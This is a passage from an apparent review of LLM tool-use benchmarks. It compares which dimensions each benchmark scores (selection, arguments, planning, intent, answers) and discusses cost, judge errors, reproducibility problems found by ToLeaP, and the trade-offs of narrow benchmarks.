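| τ²-Bench | 2025 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| TRAJECT-Bench | 2025 | Required | Required | Required | Scored | Scored |
| MCPVerse | 2025 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Toolathlon | 2025 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Absent |
| WildToolBench | 2026 | Required | Scored | Required | Scored | Absent |
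| MCP-Bench | 2026 | Scored | Required | Scored | Scored | Scored |
| MCP-Atlas | 2026 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| ToolFailBench | 2026 | Required | Required | Absent | Scored | Scored |
| ParamBench | 2026 | Required | Required | Absent | Scored | Absent |

Twelve of the 20 require all five dimensions, but only ToolEyes scores all five. MCP-Bench comes next with four.

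Fourteen benchmarks score tool selection separately. Of these, six also give separate scores for answers, five for planning, four for format and two for intent. The remaining six benchmarks report only whole-task results, and four of them date from 2025 or 2026.

Some of the marks are debatable. WildToolBench's mark for intent is based on tasks where the right response is a clarifying question, and ToolSandbox's mark for selection is based on tasks where a necessary tool is missing. The marks also don't show how well a benchmark scores a dimension. API-Bank compares the wording of answers, and it gets the same mark for them as ToolFailBench, which uses the much better method of checking whether a reply uses the tool's result. The 20 benchmarks aren't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

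### Why most benchmarks score so little

Many requests have several valid plans and answers, which makes plans and answers harder to score than calls. This may explain why the benchmarks in the table score calls most often and plans and answers much less often. Designers can overcome this difficulty, as TaskBench does by comparing dependencies instead of sequences.

Benchmarks score intent comprehension less often than any other dimension, largely because it is hard to provide a user who can answer questions and to separate misunderstandings from later mistakes.

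Early errors can also leave nothing to score later on. When GPT-4's search failed in API-Bank, the benchmark gave little evidence of whether the model could have called the right tool. MetaTool, T-Eval, UltraTool and ParamBench avoid this by supplying the earlier steps or isolating one decision, but none of them scores the final reply. Benchmarks that let the model work through the whole task usually report only whether it succeeded. This explanation fits both kinds of narrow benchmark in the table.

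ToolEyes and MCP-Bench address the problem with an LLM judge, which can give credit for a good plan even if a later call fails. But an early error can still lower every score, as it did for LLaMA-2-chat-70B in ToolEyes.

Cost is also a plausible reason, depending on what designers have to pay for. Li and colleagues spent 98 working days programming API-Bank's 73 tools. Annotation cost $8 per dialogue, or about $3,200 for all 400 dialogues, and the team discarded 21.5% of them because of errors. The tools must have cost far more than the labels. Scoring another dimension in the same dialogues would have added fairly little to the cost, at least if the annotators could have done it with a few more labels.

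LLMs have made labels cheaper still. Li and colleagues generated training dialogues for 10 cents each, and annotators found 94 of 100 samples usable. The cost of judging also seems a smaller obstacle than it was for ToolEyes, since MCP-Bench has its judge score every attempt five times.

Errors by judges remain a problem. Tang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a suitable judge because its overall verdicts were consistent with people's. For ToolAlpaca-7B, however, GPT-4 accepted 60% of the attempts, while people accepted 73%. The model trailed ToolAlpaca-13B by ten points in GPT-4's verdicts but by only two in people's. A designer might reasonably leave out a dimension that only a judge can score, although audits have also found many errors in benchmarks that use references and state checks.

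A benchmark's purpose also affects how many dimensions it covers. Li et al. and Tang et al. each built a test alongside training data and a new model. They mainly needed to show that training had improved the model, and one or two scores were enough for that.

### Rerunning old benchmarks

Tools that change over time may be another reason for narrow coverage, and *ToLeaP* provides the best evidence about them. It examines 33 benchmarks and tries to make them run on any model with a single command. It reports success with seven, although its detailed account describes six, plus two added at reviewers' suggestion. It counts a benchmark as reproduced if the results of at least two models came within 5% of the published ones.

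Many of the others lacked evaluation code or correct labels, which are needed to run the tests. APIBench had no evaluation code, and MetaTool and RestBench, a test of web services, had neither code nor labels. The researchers wrote to the designers of these benchmarks and got no reply. They also list API-Bank as missing code or labels, although it has the best coverage in the two older tables.

Live tools made the work harder. The larger ToolBench could no longer connect to the online services it depends on because they had changed. The researchers tried having GPT-4o simulate the tools, but ToolLLaMA, the model trained for this benchmark, took more than ten minutes per output and over an hour per request on average. They left out several other benchmarks because adapting them to updated tools would have taken too many resources.

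Designers can avoid these problems by not running any tools, as in UltraTool, but then the model has no results to turn into an answer. The risk that tools will change is therefore a good explanation for missing answer scores. It explains missing planning or intent scores less well, because a benchmark can test those with simulated tools. Stored results can even keep the correct answer from changing, as in API-Bank, where Li and colleagues recorded the search engine's results at a fixed time and returned the same ones in every test.

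The benchmarks that passed the selection were narrower than the field as a whole. *ToLeaP* describes the measures of six: RoTBench, Seal-Tools, TaskBench, BFCL, T-Eval and InjecAgent. Together they score format, tool selection, arguments, plans and resistance to malicious instructions, but none separately measures intent comprehension or the final answer. A researcher who chooses benchmarks because they are easy to run will probably learn much more about a model's tool calls than about the conversation around them.

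The researchers also analysed more than 3,000 failures by 41 models and estimated that incorrect information in the benchmarks caused at least 10% of them. They don't break this figure down by benchmark, and they base it partly on their general experience of rerunning the tests, so it is approximate. The figure is a share of failures, so if a model failed 40% of the tasks and benchmark errors caused a tenth of those failures, its score would be about four percentage points too low.

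They also found faults in the settings. T-Eval's template for LLaMA-2 had a backslash instead of a forward slash in the marker that ends the user's instruction. Seal-Tools cut off replies after 256 tokens, before many models had finished. TaskBench required such complicated JSON that the software often couldn't read the output. These faults concern format or length, but they can also lower the scores for planning and tool selection.

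A benchmark that covers more dimensions has more places where such errors can occur. Suppose that each dimension needs its own reference or set of criteria, and that each of these is wrong for 3% of tasks. If the errors are independent, a benchmark that scores five dimensions will have at least one error in about 14% of its tasks (1 − 0.97⁵). Separate scores would make an error easier to find, but designers would have more to check.

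### The demand for one number

Ranking models requires a single number for each, and most of the recent benchmarks provide one. Hu and colleagues list 19 entries for benchmarks in which agents use websites, computers and phones, and 17 of them have task success as the measure. Even *ToLeaP*, which criticises the field for its fragmented evaluation, has a chart that averages 64 measures into one score per model. One of the benchmarks in that average, InjecAgent, measures how often attacks succeed, so a high score is bad. The average is meaningful only if the researchers reversed those results first.

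But a benchmark can rank models and still report separate scores. ToolEyes and MCP-Bench both publish an overall score alongside its component scores, and BFCL measures sensitivity to format without including it in the total. The demand for one number therefore explains which results get attention better than it explains which dimensions designers measure. There is also little direct evidence that this demand leads designers to omit dimensions, since none of these papers reports leaving one out to simplify a ranking.

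### The case for narrow benchmarks

Narrow coverage can have advantages. ParamBench can separate errors in the arguments from errors in choosing a tool, which a broad benchmark can do only if it also controls what information the model has at each step. Narrow tests are also usually easier to rerun, and a designer who works on one dimension can include more varied and difficult cases.

An experiment in *ToLeaP* shows what controlling one part can add. On 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.88% and GPT-4o 47.62%. After reading the failed attempts, the researchers judged that in more than 70% of them the model had missed an important detail from earlier in the task, such as which folder it was working in. When they reran the failed tasks and told the model the detail just before it needed it, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 52.4% of them and GPT-4o in 60.9%.

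The original scores did not show this. The researchers used the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, so luck on the second attempt probably explains little of the improvement. But they wrote the hints after seeing what had gone wrong, and a hint may have revealed the next step as well as the missing detail. The result is good evidence that the models could often act correctly once they had the right information, but weaker evidence that forgetting was the only problem.

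The researchers object to testing abilities in isolation. They argue that the abilities depend on one another, and that training a model to write tool calls in a particular format may weaken its general command of language. A test of tool calls alone would show the improvement in calls but not the decline in other abilities. Several narrow tests would show the decline if one of them measured the affected ability.

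The greater danger is that readers treat a narrow score as a measure of tool use in general. If UltraTool had tested only planning, LLaMA-2-7B would have looked fairly close to the best models, even though it failed almost everything else.
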